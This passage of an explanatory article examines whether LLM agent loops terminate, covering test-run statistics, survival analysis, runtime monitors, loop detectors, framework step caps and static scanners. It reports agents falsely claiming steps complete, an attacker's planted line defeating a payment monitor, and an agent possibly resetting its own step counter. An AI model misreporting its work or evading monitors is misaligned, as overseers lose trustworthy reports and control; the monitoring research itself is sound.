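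With N clean runs, the limit is about 3/N. A limit of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and one in a million takes about three million. If one of 300 runs takes too long, the limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

A run that never stops also takes more than 100 passes, so the chance of an endless run is below about 1% too. But suppose that 0.5% of runs get stuck forever. The chance of 300 clean runs is then 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. A team that makes an irrelevant change after each failed batch and tests again would need four or five attempts on average to get a clean batch, and the fault would still be there. If the agent then runs 10,000 times a day, about 50 runs a day will get stuck. Almost-sure termination requires the chance of an endless run to be exactly zero, and no number of clean runs can bring the upper limit down to zero.

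The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs on each of 30 prompts make 300 runs, but if the prompt alone determines whether the agent gets stuck, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises to about 9.5%.

Even a sound bound applies only to the mix of inputs the tester sampled from. If a third of tomorrow's tickets are in a language that none of the tests used, the 1% may be far off. An attacker is a worse problem, because if one prompt in a million makes the agent loop forever, he needs to find it only once and can then send it every time. The bound also applies only to the model, instructions and tools that were tested. Once the provider replaces the model, the 300 runs no longer establish a bound for the agent in use.

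The bound also doesn't describe what happens to runs that go over 100 passes. They might all finish by pass 110, or they might all continue until the account runs out of credit. To find out, a tester has to look at the runs that the limit ended.

### Runs that the cap cut short

Statisticians call such a run right-censored, because its stopping time is known only to be later than the end of observation. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study closes, and they developed survival analysis to deal with it. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes these methods for agent systems and stresses that one must not discard the information in censored cases.

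In a hypothetical test, an agent runs ten times with a cap of 30 passes per run. Five runs stop by themselves, after 4, 6, 9, 15 and 20 passes. A user shuts two down after pass 10 because she needs the computer, and the other three reach the cap.

Dropping the unfinished runs makes the agent look quicker and more reliable than it is, because long runs are the most likely to be unfinished. The remaining runs stopped after 10.8 passes on average, and none took more than 20. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) warns of significant bias from this shortcut in medical data. Counting the five unfinished runs as if they had stopped when somebody ended them is also wrong, because it treats a run that might have gone on forever as one of 30 passes.

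The Kaplan-Meier method uses each run for as long as anyone observed it. Whenever a run stops, it multiplies the estimated share still running by the fraction of observed runs that carried on:

| Pass | Runs under observation | Event | Estimated share still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | one stops | 90% |
| 6 | 9 | one stops | 80% |
| 9 | 8 | one stops | 70% |
| 10 | 7 | the user ends two | 70% |
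| 15 | 5 | one stops | 56% |
| 20 | 4 | one stops | 42% |
| 30 | 3 | the cap ends three | 42% |

An estimated 42% of runs need more than 30 passes. This estimate assumes that the user's reason for ending two runs early was unrelated to how long they would have lasted. If she ended them because they looked stuck, 42% is too low.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to an experiment in which an agent's part ends when it makes a claim. Agents that haven't made a claim by step 20 are censored at that step. The analysis also estimates the hazard, which is the chance that an agent stops at a given step if it hasn't already stopped. It fits a separate baseline for each step, so the chance can vary between steps. A third measure is the area under the survival curve up to the cap, which gives the average number of steps when steps beyond the cap aren't counted.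 For the ten runs above, that average is 19.4 passes.

None of these measures extends past the cap without a further assumption. In the earlier loop, whose chances of stopping are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about 52% of runs are still going after 30 passes, and nearly all of those never stop. If the chance were instead one in ten on every pass from the 31st on, every run would stop with probability one. The two loops behave identically through pass 30, so no number of runs capped at 30 passes can distinguish them.

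### How often agents reach their limits

Agents in recent benchmarks run into their caps often. Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, gave nine models 1,600 office tasks each, such as updating a spreadsheet from receipts scattered across emails. The cap was 30 steps. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Reached the cap | Declared the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 10% | 88% |
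| GPT-5 | 17% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 25% | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% | 58% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 58% | 35% |

The reference solutions take two to five steps, and Gemini-3.1-Pro needed 8.7 on average for the tasks it passed. So a run that reaches step 30 has probably gone wrong, though the benchmark can't establish whether it would have stopped. An agent's declaration that it has finished is weak evidence by itself that it did the task correctly, since no model got more than 60% of the tasks right.

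The logs sometimes show what the agent was doing. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of a small web-browsing model with a budget of 30 steps. Of these, 11 ended cleanly. In 71, the agent repeated itself unproductively, for example by clicking the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. In another 8, it used up the budget without repeating itself this way.

If a run was repeating itself when it reached the cap, it is plausible that more steps would not have helped. In other cases, a cap cuts off runs that were about to succeed. *iOSWorld* (2026) tested phone agents with a limit of 50 steps. On tasks that require finding patterns in a user's data, such as the user's most common taxi route, Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 17% by step 30 and 54% by step 50. With a cap of 30, about two thirds of these successes would have counted as failures. Across five leading models,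 51% of the 422 failed runs used all 50 steps. These made up roughly a third of all the models' runs, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded with a few more steps.

Rerunning failed tests with a higher limit can show whether the agent needed more room to finish. *Reveree* (2026) did this with agents that work out what a compiled program does. A Claude Opus model had run out of budget in 85% of its failures. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per problem let it solve 14% of the problems it had failed. It might solve the remaining 86% with $6, or it might not solve them with any budget.

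Agents differ in how they fail, even on the same problems. Codex gave up in 98% of its failures in *Reveree*, so almost all its stopping times were known. *RetroAgent* (2026), a system that plans how to synthesise a molecule, rarely ran out of options. On two sets of target molecules, about 96% and 94% of its failures came from a limit of 120 turns or a rule that ends a run after five turns without a successful step.

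Agents can therefore fail often even when few of their runs reach the cap. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents build on their own earlier code over a series of steps, each with a time budget. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of using up that budget, though this was 39% for Qwen 3.8 Max and 24% for MiMo 2.6 Pro. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent stopped by itself, reported that the step was complete, and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement.

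## What a runtime monitor can and cannot conclude

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the record of a run while the run is in progress. After each new entry, it outputs "yes", "no" or "not yet" as its verdict on some claim about the run. Testing usually ends before an agent goes into service, whereas a monitor can check every run in service, including one that an attacker has steered into a loop. But it reads only the runs that happen, so it can't establish that an agent always stops. Often it can't even determine whether the current run will stop.

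### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define these verdicts in a logic called LTL₃. It has the same formulas as linear temporal logic but evaluates them on finite records. Given a claim and the record so far, consider every infinite way in which the record could continue. The verdict is

- "yes" if the claim is true for every continuation,
- "no" if it is true for none,
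- "not yet" if it is true for some and false for others.

A run that stops fits this definition if we let its last entry, "done", repeat for ever.

A monitor's "yes" or "no" is final, because every continuation of a longer record is also a continuation of the shorter one. "Not yet" means only that the record doesn't determine the answer. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) therefore treats it as the absence of a truth value, not as a third truth value.

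A monitor can compute its verdicts by replacing the claim, after each entry, with what remains to be shown. If the claim is "the agent finishes within 100 passes", then after one pass without finishing, it remains to show that the agent finishes within 99 more. After 100 such passes, the claim has become false. If the claim is "the agent eventually finishes", a pass without finishing leaves the same claim to be shown, so the monitor still has no verdict after a million such passes.

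Amjad and colleagues prove that this technique gives the right verdicts if the monitor recognises every remaining claim that is bound to be true or bound to be false, which can require a slow check. For example, "the agent will at some point call the search tool, or will at some point do something else" is bound to be true before the run begins, although neither half is settled. So a monitor can't always get the verdict on a compound claim by combining the verdicts on its parts.

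Bauer and colleagues instead build a finite-state machine for each formula before the run starts. The machine gives each verdict at the earliest entry that determines it. When they tried this on a collection of common specifications, almost all the machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. Monitors of this kind need little computation, so the limits below are not due to a lack of computing power.

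### Finishing, finishing in time, and answering every request

The table compares five claims. The first two are about an agent that is supposed to finish, and the other three are about one that handles a mailbox continuously.

| Claim | Can a record confirm it? | Can a record refute it? | Is it always settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent eventually finishes | yes | no | no |
| The agent finishes within 100 passes | yes | yes | yes, by pass 100 |
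| No message ever goes to an outside address | no | yes | no |
| The owner gives approval, and no message goes out before that | yes | yes | no |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | no | no | no |

"The agent eventually finishes" is a guarantee property, so if it is true, some finite record confirms it. No record can refute it, because an agent that is still running could finish on the next pass. When the accounting agent made 15,000 calls in under an hour, a monitor for this claim would have correctly output "not yet" after every call.

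The claim about outside addresses is a safety property, meaning that whenever it is false, some finite record refutes it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs combines a safety property with a liveness property, which no finite record can refute. Amjad and colleagues give a new proof of this theorem. Total correctness combines the safety property "the agent never finishes with a wrong result" with the liveness property "the agent finishes".

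A monitor cannot reach a verdict on the claim that every request eventually gets an answer, however long the record. Suppose the agent has answered all 500 requests so far. The claim is false if the next request never gets an answer, and true if all later requests get one. Both outcomes are also possible when ten requests in the record are unanswered, since the answers may still come. A monitor for this claim would output "not yet" forever, so there is no point in running it.

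The claim about approval has a different weakness. The monitor can refute it if a message comes before approval and confirm it if approval comes first, but if neither ever happens, the monitor never reaches a verdict.

Only the claim "finishes within 100 passes" is certain to get a verdict. Amjad and colleagues prove that the claims every run settles are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. If each entry has finitely many possible values, then for each such claim there is a fixed number N such that every record settles the claim within N entries. If there were no such N, some records of every length would leave the claim open. By König's lemma, some infinite run would then leave it open forever, contradicting the assumption that every run settles it.

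Suppose that a claim of this kind implies that the agent stops, and that a record of N entries confirms it. The agent must have stopped by then, because otherwise the record could continue without end and the claim would be true of an endless run. Any claim about stopping that a monitor is certain to settle therefore limits the length of the run, even if its wording doesn't mention a limit.

### What a deadline changes

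The claim "the agent finishes within 100 passes" is stronger than "the agent eventually finishes", so a monitor that confirms the first also confirms the second. But if the agent is still running after 100 passes, the monitor has refuted only the first claim, because the agent may still finish later.

That may be reason enough to stop it, and any sensible limit on calls would have stopped the accounting agent within minutes. But the number 100 comes from what the owner is willing to pay for, not from the agent's code. In version B of the support agent, where a ticket may open any finite number of less severe ones, every run stops, but no deadline is long enough for all of them.

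A deadline helps less with the claim about requests. "Every request gets an answer within five passes" is a safety property, so the monitor can refute it as soon as one answer is overdue. It can't confirm the claim while more requests may arrive.

The verdict also depends on whether the deadline counts passes or minutes. Amjad and colleagues assume that every finite record will eventually get another entry. An agent that hangs in its seventh pass, waiting for a tool that never responds, breaks this assumption. The record stays at six complete passes, so the verdict on "finishes within 100 passes" stays at "not yet". A deadline in minutes avoids this problem because the clock keeps running while the agent hangs.

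Checking a time limit after a run requires a record with timestamps. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran existing monitors on the recorded agent runs of three security benchmarks and found that none of the records had timestamps. The records also contained few approvals, which made rules such as "no deletion without earlier approval" unreliable, because with no approvals on record that rule fires on every deletion. Five general rules of this type fired on 70.1% of successful attacks in one benchmark, but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs. The monitoring software did not cause these problems, since three independent monitors flagged exactly the same 347 of 483 attacks on another benchmark.

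A monitor's verdict is also no more trustworthy than the record it reads. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checks where a payment's recipient came from, and an attacker who planted a single line defeated it on 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

### When a repeated state proves that a loop is endless

In LTL₃, no record refutes "the agent eventually finishes", because LTL₃ allows for every continuation of the record, including those the program could never produce. People can sometimes prove that a running program is stuck forever because they know something about the program. Version A of the support agent removes one ticket per pass and opens none, so with 12 tickets it is certain to finish in 12 passes, but the LTL₃ verdict stays at "not yet" until the queue is empty. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes predictive monitors, which use a model of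 the system to reach verdicts from fewer observations.

A repeated state can rule out every continuation in which the program stops. Suppose that a loop is in the same state before pass 10 and before pass 14. The proof that it will never stop needs three conditions:

- The body is deterministic, so the same state always leads to the same next state.
- The comparison covers the whole state, meaning everything that can affect a later pass.
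- Nothing outside the program changes that state or affects what the body does.

Then the state before pass 11 equals the state before pass 15, the state before pass 12 equals the one before pass 16, and so on. The loop goes through the same four states forever. The guard was true in all four, so it will never be false.

*Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* (Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that does this for ordinary programs. When a user suspects that a program has frozen, Jolt attaches to it and compares its state at the start of each pass through the loop with its state one pass earlier. To avoid copying all of the program's memory, Jolt records only the locations that the last pass wrote to and their values.

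One example is ctags, a tool that indexes source code. One of its loops was supposed to move through a line of text looking for quotation marks, but a bug made each pass start again from the beginning of the line, so on some lines the loop found the same marks every time. Jolt detected seven of the eight endless loops in the evaluation, each in under a second. It missed the eighth because that loop changed the program's state on every pass.

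Jolt could also make the program jump to the code after the loop. In all eight cases this gave more useful output than killing the program, and in two the output was identical to that of the developers' later, corrected version. *Bolt*, by Kling, Misailovic and colleagues, extended the approach to programs nobody had prepared in advance, and to loops that run for a long time but do end.

Comparing neighbouring passes misses a loop that alternates between two states. A detector can catch cycles of any length by saving the state at passes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and comparing each new state with the latest saved one. If the three conditions are met and the program has finitely many states, this detector eventually catches every endless run. Monitoring such a program therefore eventually shows whether it stops, without a deadline, although the wait may be very long.

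### Why the proof fails for agents

A language-model agent usually violates all three conditions.

An agent loop's body isn't deterministic, because the program draws the model's words at random. The function from the bisheng project described at the start could send the model the same history twice. Suppose that with this history, the model has a one-in-ten chance of replying without a tool call, which ends the loop. The state then repeats on most passes, which proves that an endless run is possible, but the loop stops with probability one, after ten passes on average.

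The environment can also change. An agent may start a long computation and check every minute whether it has finished. Each check can leave the agent in the same state as the one before, until the computation ends and the reply changes.

A monitor also can't observe the whole state. Ferrando notes that it can observe a language model's outputs and perhaps some probabilities, but not the model's full internal state. Agents also depend on files, databases and websites that the log covers only in part. Bauer and colleagues noted that, for software in general, an observed state usually contains only a few variables, so seeing the same one twice doesn't imply that the loop can repeat for ever.

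The message history of most agents grows on every pass, so their complete state never repeats. A detector that ignores the history and compares only the latest tool calls will find repetitions, but it is only a heuristic. Those repetitions don't prove anything about later passes, because the model will receive a longer history next time.

A detector that counts identical calls can raise a false alarm when an agent has a good reason to repeat itself, or catch a stuck agent too late. If an agent checks once a minute on a computation that takes 30 minutes, a detector that fires after five identical calls will interrupt useful work. Raising the threshold to 31 avoids this, but then a stuck agent makes 30 useless calls before the detector fires.

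The detector also misses agents that make no progress but never repeat a call. An agent might search for "refund policy", then "refund policy 2026", then "current refund policy", and be no closer to an answer after forty searches.

A monitor that compares the tools' results as well as the calls can still make both errors. A healthy check may return "still running" thirty times in a row, and a useless call may return the same error message with a new timestamp each time, so every result looks different. Giving the agent a separate tool that waits for a computation to end, with a time limit, would help more. The agent would then have less reason to repeat a call, so a repetition would be better evidence of a fault.

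Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few runs are stuck. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are stuck, and the detector flags 90% of these but also 5% of the healthy runs. It then raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

### A detector at work in a genetics pipeline

In *RADAgent*, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) evaluated a detector of repeated calls in a working agent that processes genetic data in 16 steps. The agent uses a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model running on the researchers' own machine, and they tested it on samples from 476 crayfish. Each step is a separate agent loop capped at 200 tool calls. If the model keeps making the same call, the surrounding program tells it to stop using tools and write a summary.

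This happened 14 times, in 6 sessions. In 12 cases the model obeyed and the loop ended. In the other two the loop continued until it reached the cap. Of those 12 steps, 8 succeeded and 4 failed. The failures include all three cases in the step that assembles the genetic catalogue.

The 86% success rate is uncertain because it comes from only 14 cases. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 96%, but cases from the same session may not be independent. Guo and colleagues also didn't compare these cases with real loops left alone, so some of the 12 might have ended a few calls later anyway. Five of the 14 alarms came from the step that aligns the DNA sequences, a long job that the agent sometimes runs in the background and checks repeatedly. The researchers don't report how many of the repeated calls were legitimate checks.

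The controlled comparison used two simulated models. One was written to repeat itself until told to stop, and the other to repeat itself whatever happened. The first stopped on its fourth turn when the program intervened, and ran to the cap without the intervention. The second always ran to the cap. This confirms that the detector's code works as intended, but doesn't show how often a real model would stop when told to.

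A different monitor in the same system checks the files that each step should produce. Over 16 runs of the pipeline, it found valid files 15 times after a step had ended without reporting success. In nine of these cases, the model had wrongly reported failure. In the other six, it had completed the work but kept going until it used up all 200 calls.

The file check also makes errors because it looks mainly at whether files exist and have roughly the right structure. In a test with artificial faults, it detected 39 of the 87 it could have caught.

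### Loops that settle down

Some detectors compare the meanings of outputs instead of matching calls. They convert each output to an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If successive outputs have almost the same embedding, the loop may have nothing left to add.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) studied how outputs move in this space. The experiment compared two loops that started from the same sentence about music and ran for 50 passes on a model with 8 billion parameters. On each pass, the model received only the latest sentence and had no tools. In one loop, it had to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. In the other, it had to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea.

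With the rewriting prompt, the similarity between neighbouring sentences stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and the sentences settled into a stable group from about pass 21. With the negation prompt, the similarity mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6, and no stable group formed. The prompt can greatly change how a loop behaves, but one starting sentence and two prompts provide only limited evidence about other loops.

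Tacheny calls a loop contractive if, from some pass on, it stays in a single group forever. No finite record can prove or disprove this, because a loop that has stayed in one group for 30 passes may still leave it, and one that has moved between groups for 50 passes may still settle. Tacheny therefore makes no claim about a loop's behavior in the limit.

A loop can also settle without stopping. The 50-pass limit was the only stop condition in either loop. Without it, the rewriting loop could have gone on producing near-copies of one sentence forever. To stop a loop that has settled, the surrounding program needs a rule that ends the loop when the output no longer changes much.

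Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested such a rule. One model instance, the writer, drafts an answer to a question. Another, the critic, comments on the draft, and the writer revises it. The program stops when the distance between the embeddings of successive drafts is below 0.06 twice in a row, or when it reaches a cap on the number of rounds.

The paper proves that the loop always stops, but the proof depends only on the limit on rounds. The counter goes up by one each round, and the program ends the loop when it reaches the limit, whatever the drafts contain. The proof would still be valid without the rule about meaning. An earlier version of the project claimed that each revision brings drafts closer together by at least a fixed factor, which would force them towards a single final text. Shrivastava withdrew this claim because nothing establishes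 that a language model behaves that way.

The remaining claim, that the distance between successive drafts doesn't increase on average, is a conjecture. In a test on 60 questions, the distances fell on average, but they fell at every round in only about 5% of cases. Even if the conjecture is true, the rule about meaning might never end the loop, because the distances could level off at 0.1 and never reach the threshold of 0.06.

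A small distance also does not show that the drafts have stopped changing. A distance of 0.06 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees between two embeddings. Five changes of nearly this size in the same direction add up to more than a right angle, so the first and last drafts would count as unrelated under this measure. The rule would stop such a loop after two of these changes, and the answer would count as settled.

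The test compared several stopping rules on the same drafts, with a limit of six rounds. A language model also scored the quality of each final answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning has stopped changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Meaning, quality score or critic's approval | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
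| Critic's approval only | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always after one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

None of these differences in quality is statistically significant. The rule about meaning saved 38% of the tokens, but stopping after three rounds saved more at about the same quality, and stopping after the first draft saved the most. On these questions the savings came from doing fewer rounds, and the test provides no evidence that the detector was good at recognising a finished answer. Scoring quality in every round used more tokens than it saved.

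The result for the critic matters most for termination. The critic's approval saved no rounds, and the loop ran until it reached the cap. Ending a loop when a second model approves the work is a natural design, and it looks safer than letting the writer decide for itself.

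## Static analysis of agent code, and what a step cap proves

A step cap gives any loop a ranking function. The surrounding program counts the passes and includes the count in the guard:

```
steps = 0
while the task is not done and steps < cap:
    take a step
    steps = steps + 1
```

The number cap − steps is positive whenever the guard is true, and it falls by one on every pass. The loop therefore makes at most cap passes from any starting state, whatever the model writes or the tools return. This holds even for version C of the support agent, where a ticket can lead to others of the same severity and the loop has no ranking function without the counter.

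The proof assumes that every pass finishes, that only the last line of the loop changes the counter, and that nothing raises the cap. A single tool call that hangs forever keeps the loop from ending, even with a cap. A Ralph loop keeps its lasting state in files, so if the counter is in one of those files, the agent may be able to reset it.

### What the loop no longer guarantees

When a loop with a cap ends, its guard is false, which means that the task is done or the count has reached the cap. If φ is the original guard and α is the body, including the line that adds 1, then

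[while (φ ∧ steps < cap) do α](¬φ ∨ steps ≥ cap)

is true in every state. Without the cap, the same formula would end in ¬φ alone.

With a step cap, version C's loop always ends, but tickets may still be waiting when it does. The original loop may run forever, but its queue is empty if it ends, so the cap removes partial correctness for the specification "the queue is empty at the end". Invariants survive because the cap only prevents further passes. For example, if every removed ticket has a log entry after each pass, the same is true when the cap ends the loop.

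The surrounding program can determine which exit the loop took by testing φ again afterward. Checking the counter isn't enough, because the agent may have emptied the queue on the last permitted pass.

Whether a cap stops runs too early depends on the loop. In version A, which removes one ticket per pass, a cap equal to the initial number of tickets never cuts a run short. In version B, every fixed cap cuts off some runs that would have finished.

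### Default caps

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, the cap is called max_turns. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the loop ends when the model produces text of the required type without tool calls. If the run exceeds max_turns first, the library raises an error. The default in a late 2025 version is 10 turns, according to a copy of the library's interface published by the software company Tessl. When one agent hands the conversation to another, the same loop continues with the new agent.

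Developers can replace the error with a fallback answer. In OpenAI's example, the cap is 3 and the fallback asks the user to narrow the request. The fallback appears in the same field as an ordinary final answer, so a program that checks only whether the field contains text would record a success.

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes do the work and whose edges determine what runs next. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* gives the default limit as 25 super-steps, which the *Graph API overview* defines as rounds of execution. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, while nodes that run in sequence use separate ones. An agent that alternates between a model node and a tool node uses two super-steps per pass, so the default limit allows about 12 passes.

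The limit doesn't bound the number of model calls. LangGraph can run one copy of a node for every item in a list in the same super-step, and the length of the list may be known only at run time. A graph that stops after three super-steps could therefore have made thousands of model calls.

LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes the limit as a way to prevent infinite loops, but LangChain also warns that complex graphs may reach the default naturally. It advises developers to look for an unintended cycle or, if the graph is just complex, to raise the limit, for instance to 1,000. A developer can't tell from the error message alone which of these to do.

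Reaching the limit can also lose work. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reported that the caller doesn't get the agent's intermediate state back once the error occurs. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a variable, remaining_steps, that counts down to the limit. The agent can check this variable, which is the ranking function cap − steps, and return what it has before the steps run out.

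The cap set in the code may not be the one that applies when the agent runs. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, another forum user, rkauf, had set a limit of 100. It worked on a local machine, but the deployed application still stopped at 25. The loop terminates in both places, but someone who read only the code would expect the wrong bound for the deployed application.

Other frameworks have caps under other names. Hou and colleagues list max_iterations in LangChain's AgentExecutor and max_iter in CrewAI, and note that AutoGen lets developers choose conditions for ending a conversation. LangChain warns that disabling max_iterations may cause an infinite loop.

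### How caps multiply

Caps on nested loops multiply. Suppose an outer loop starts an agent up to 20 times, the agent makes up to 20 passes per start with one model call each, and the program attempts each call up to 3 times. The limit is then

20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 model calls.

Each of these numbers looks small, and they may be in three different files. At the accounting agent's average of about $3.33 per API call, 1,200 calls would cost $4,000. If each attempt can take ten minutes to time out, the run can last more than eight days.

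Adding a helper agent makes the limit much larger. If every pass of the agent also calls one helper with a cap of 20, each pass can involve 21 model calls instead of one, and the total rises to 25,200 attempts. A cap on turns doesn't limit how many helpers a single reply may request at once, and each additional helper adds up to 20 more calls to that pass.

A shared budget keeps the caps on nested loops from multiplying. If every model call draws on one budget of 200 calls, the total is at most 200, however deeply the loops are nested. But this proves termination only if every pass through a loop uses some of the budget. An outer loop could restart an agent forever if the agent crashes each time before its first model call, so the outer loop still needs its own cap.

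### A language in which every loop has a cap

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, builds the cap into a language for describing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for defining and applying functions, with model calls, tool calls, memory and a loop called a bounded fixpoint. The loop is written fixₙ, where n is the cap, and two rules define it. In simplified notation, with e for the body and v for the current state, they are:

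- fix₀ e v = v
- fixₙ e v = e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v, if n is above 0

The body receives the state and a function that continues the loop with the cap reduced by one. In a typical agent, the body calls the model, runs the tool named in the model's output and then calls this function. If the output names the special "terminate" tool, the body returns the state without continuing.

The loop returns the current state unchanged both when it runs out of passes and when the agent chooses "terminate". A caller who sees only the result therefore can't tell whether the agent finished or was cut off, unless the state records which happened.

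Liu's termination theorem is that fixₙ stops after at most n unfoldings (uses of the second rule) if every model and tool call returns. The proof is by induction on n. When n = 0, the loop stops at once. For larger n, Liu argues in the printed proof that the body can call the continuing function at most once, and that this call takes at most n − 1 further unfoldings, for a total of at most n.

The typing rules don't enforce "at most once". They require the body to have the type

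(τ → τ) → (τ → τ),

which means that it turns one function on states into another. A body that continues the loop twice in a row also has this type:

e s x = s(s(x))

Here s is the continuing function and x is the state. Let U(n) be the number of unfoldings with this body under a cap of n. Then U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2·U(n − 1), so U(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. A cap of 3 allows 7 unfoldings and a cap of 20 allows 1,048,575.

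The loop still stops, because both calls have a lower cap than the call that made them. However, n bounds how deeply the calls are nested, but it bounds their total number only when the loop body continues at most once. The number of calls grows at the same rate when an agent splits every task in two and gives each half to a copy of itself. The ordinary agent loops that Liu's compiler produces from configuration files don't have this problem, since each pass takes one branch and continues at most once.

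The error matters more for costs. Liu also states that a loop costs at most n times its most expensive call, giving the example of 20 steps at $0.01 per model call, which cost at most $0.20. With the doubling body and one model call per unfolding, the maximum would be $10,485.75.

Even an ordinary loop can exceed the stated bound if its tools cost money. The proof assumes one model or tool call per pass, but a normal pass makes one of each. Liu's own tests limit calls to twice the cap, or 2n. For a research agent with a cap of 20, that limit is 40 calls, and the recorded number was 15.

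Liu verified the theory with the proof assistant Coq, in 1,519 lines that contain 42 theorems and no unproved steps. Coq guarantees that the theorems follow from the formal definitions, so the termination theorem must be consistent with the doubling body, for instance by bounding the depth of the calls. The definitions include an axiom that every model and tool call returns a value. Liu acknowledges that timeouts and rate limits may make this axiom false for real services. The surrounding program can make it true by enforcing a time limit on each call and returning an error when the limit expires.

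### What 835 configurations contain

Every loop in λ_A has a cap, but real configurations may leave it out. Liu therefore built a linter, a program that scans files for likely mistakes, and ran it on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. It found 483 without a "terminate" tool and sorted them by what else could end the loop:

| Other way to end the loop | Configurations |
|---|---|
| None found | 88 |
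| A step cap | 95 |
| Logic inside the framework | 300 |

Liu calls the 88 configurations in the first row genuine risks, but this conclusion comes from analysing the files, without observing endless runs.

A setting missing from a configuration file may be in the accompanying code. Liu checked by hand 50 errors that the linter reported in configurations outside CrewAI. The errors concerned the prompt, the model or the step limit, not the "terminate" tool, and 23 were false alarms because the code supplied the missing setting. When the linter also analysed the Python code, it recognised 22 of the 23 as false alarms. The study's main result, that 94.1% of the configurations are structurally incomplete, has the same limitation. It means that the configuration file alone doesn't define a complete agent, which may be how the framework is supposed to work.

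### Checking that a cap covers the right loop

Finding a cap somewhere in a program doesn't establish that it limits the loop in question. Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to check this in Python code. One of their examples comes from an NVIDIA project, a virtual assistant for customer service. Simplified, the code is:

```
while true:
    reply = call the model with the messages so far
    if the reply has no tool call and no text:
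        add "Respond with a real output." to the messages
    else:
        return the reply
```

The developer's intention is clear: if the model returns an empty reply, ask again. IAL-Scan analyses the loop in four steps:

1. **Translate the code into a common form.** IAL-Scan parses the Python files and records loops, model and tool calls, changes to the state, exits and caps. Here it finds an unlimited loop, a model call, a growing list of messages and an exit that depends on the reply. This intermediate representation is the same for all eight agent frameworks that the tool supports.
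2. **Build a dependence graph.** The graph connects the loop to the model call, the model call to the update of the messages, and the update back to the loop. It also includes connections that a framework creates without any visible loop in the code, such as two LangGraph nodes that each lead to the other.
3. **Search for cycles.** IAL-Scan ignores the exits for now and looks for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. It keeps a group if the agent can enter it and if it contains costly calls or a growing state. It discards common harmless loops, such as those that read a list of results page by page.
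4. **Check whether a bound covers the cycle.** IAL-Scan determines what decides whether the loop continues, which in this case is the model's reply. It then looks for a cap, timeout or budget that limits the whole cycle and finds none. The "return" statement doesn't count as a bound, because the model may never produce the reply that leads to it.

The fourth step would also reject a cap in the wrong place. For example, if each pass called another agent with its own limit of 20 turns, that limit would bound each pass but not the number of passes.

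IAL-Scan accepts a framework's default cap as a bound if it covers the cycle. LangGraph's default cap of 25 super-steps may not cover the loop in the NVIDIA function. The function takes a state and a configuration, as a LangGraph node does. If it runs as a node, all the repeated model calls happen within one super-step, so the framework's counter doesn't advance. Replacing "while true" with a loop that raises an error after three failed attempts would give the code its own bound.

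After the four steps, GPT-5.5 reviews a short extract of each candidate's code. It can only discard candidates, for example because it finds a cap or the loop belongs to a test.

### What IAL-Scan found

Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 repositories containing 33 million lines of Python. The static analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 discarded 266 of them, and the researchers confirmed 68 of the remaining 74 by hand, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and agent conversations with no cap on turns (14).

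The other six reports were false alarms because the loops did have bounds. The tool had missed limits that are hard to recognise from the code, such as counters outside the loop's body and a default of three iterations.

The researchers also removed one part of the tool at a time and ran each reduced version on the 264 projects:

| Version | Candidates | Reports | Confirmed failures found | False alarms |
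|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tool | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| No framework models | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| No test for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| No check of bounds | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| No filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| No review by GPT-5.5 | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The framework models and the GPT-5.5 review clearly prevent many false alarms. The evidence that the bound check does so is much weaker, since removing it added only 25 candidates. The GPT-5.5 review also looks for bounds, so it may compensate when the check is removed.

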